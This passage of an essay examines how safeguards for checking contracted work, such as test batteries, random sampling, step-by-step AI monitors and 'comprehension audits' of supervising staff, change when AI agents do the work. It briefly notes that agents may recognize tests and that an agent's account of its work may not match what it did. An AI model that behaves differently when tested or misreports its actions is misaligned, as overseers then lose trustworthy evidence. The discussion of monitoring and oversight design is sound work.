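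The wholesaler can also have AI agents do the same job several times. At $50 per attempt, ten attempts cost $500, compared with $50,000 for ten human contractors at $5,000 each. A person with two days to check the work can start where the attempts disagree, though copies of a model will often make the same mistake.

Testing agents before hiring them is cheap for the same reason. To show with 95% confidence that a worker's fault rate is below 1%, a client needs 299 jobs in a row without a fault. That would cost about $15,000 with agents and about $1.5 million with human contractors, who would lose patience long before the end. The client can also plant errors in the jobs and count how many the agent notices. But somebody has to prepare 299 realistic jobs with known answers, the agent may recognize them as tests, and the result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested.

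Finally, a second AI system can watch every step and stop the agent before it does something harmful. Few employees would tolerate being watched this closely, and no employer could afford it. With AI agents, the main limit is false alarms. If the monitor flags one harmless step in a thousand, a job of 10,000 steps produces about ten false alarms, and a company that runs 100 such jobs a week gets about 1,000. The people who review them will soon start dismissing them without much thought. The company could set the monitor to flag fewer steps, but it would then miss more real problems.

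All of these methods could make inspection of agents better than inspection of people has ever been. This possibility is the best reason to doubt the pessimistic conclusion, which assumes that a company merely copies its old inspections. But most of these methods require a person to examine disagreements or alarms and decide what is correct, and companies are already short of reviewers.

### Audits of the people in charge

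Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether those people understand the work at all. Their proposal is for the companies developing the most advanced AI, where agents write most of the code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In a "comprehension audit," independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted the result have to answer for it, even though hundreds of agent runs may have gone into it. They meet the auditors on short notice for perhaps 90 minutes, as in an oral exam. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or compose their answers.

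The auditors ask how the work behaves, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person must be able to answer these questions about every important point. Nobody has to explain a neural network's inner workings beyond what the industry understands.

A team fails if it has even one critical gap in its understanding. The company must then pause every release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. Individuals aren't disciplined, because Bodkin and colleagues want them to admit what they don't know.

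This restores incentives where they can have an effect, because the people in the meeting are named and can anticipate being chosen. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. They expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect, just as Indonesian villages stole less when they knew that auditors were coming.

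The audits could cost a company fairly little. If a quarter of its projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Auditors who recognized only half of the failures would need about twice as many audits.

No company has tried this yet, and several of its assumptions could be wrong. The most important is that people who can explain work will also catch what is wrong with it. The students who wrote missile-defense programs for Knight and Leveson could presumably have explained their programs well, including the geometry that some of them had got wrong. An audit would catch a team that didn't understand what its agents had built, but it might miss the agents' mistake if the team had the same misunderstanding.

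Auditors also may not be able to tell what a team understood when it approved the work from what it learned the night before the meeting. And a company racing its competitors may not accept a pause. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. The researchers would prefer auditors whom the company can't choose, as in the Gujarat experiment.

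They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to get the auditors started. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. One way to find out would be to have a few people present work they hadn't directed, without telling the auditors, and see whether those people passed.

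The wholesaler could try a small version this week by picking ten refunds at random and asking the contractor to explain each one on the spot, without the agent's help. A contractor who can't explain them hasn't checked them, whatever is written in the final report.

### Sorting the safeguards

The table below sorts the main safeguards by what happens to them when an agent does the work. Some could change category. For example, if courts and legislatures gave agents assets of their own, deposits and damages might influence an agent directly.

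| Safeguard | What changes with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| **Carries over** | |
| Tests with known answers, and formal proofs | Little, but they still cover only what somebody thought to specify, and the agent must not see the answers |
| Random samples of finished work | Little, if the client draws the sample after delivery |
| Hold points before irreversible steps | Little, if the approver has time to look |
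| Evidence from outside, such as banks or customers | Nothing, because it doesn't depend on who did the work |
| **Needs change** | |
| Code review and peer review | Detection rates from human work may not apply, and the final reviewer should be one the agent couldn't consult |
| Second opinions | A copy of the same model adds little, so the client needs a different model and preferably different evidence |
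| Track record | It covers many more jobs, but the client has to rebuild part of it after each update |
| Licenses | A certificate has to name a version and a range of tasks |
| Reports from colleagues | Agents need a way to reach a person who can stop the work |
| **Works only through a person or firm** | |
| Retention, warranties and bonds | They influence the contractor or company that stands behind the agent |
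| Damages and liability insurance | They give developers and users a reason to check, but don't deter the agent |
| Loss of future business | It influences the developer, mostly when it trains the next model |
| Having to explain the work | Responsible people can do this in a comprehension audit, while an agent's own explanation may not match what it did |
| **No counterpart** | |
| Prison | Nobody can imprison an agent, and switching it off may not deter it |
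| Shame, or the loss of a career | An agent has no career, and nobody knows how to make it feel shame |
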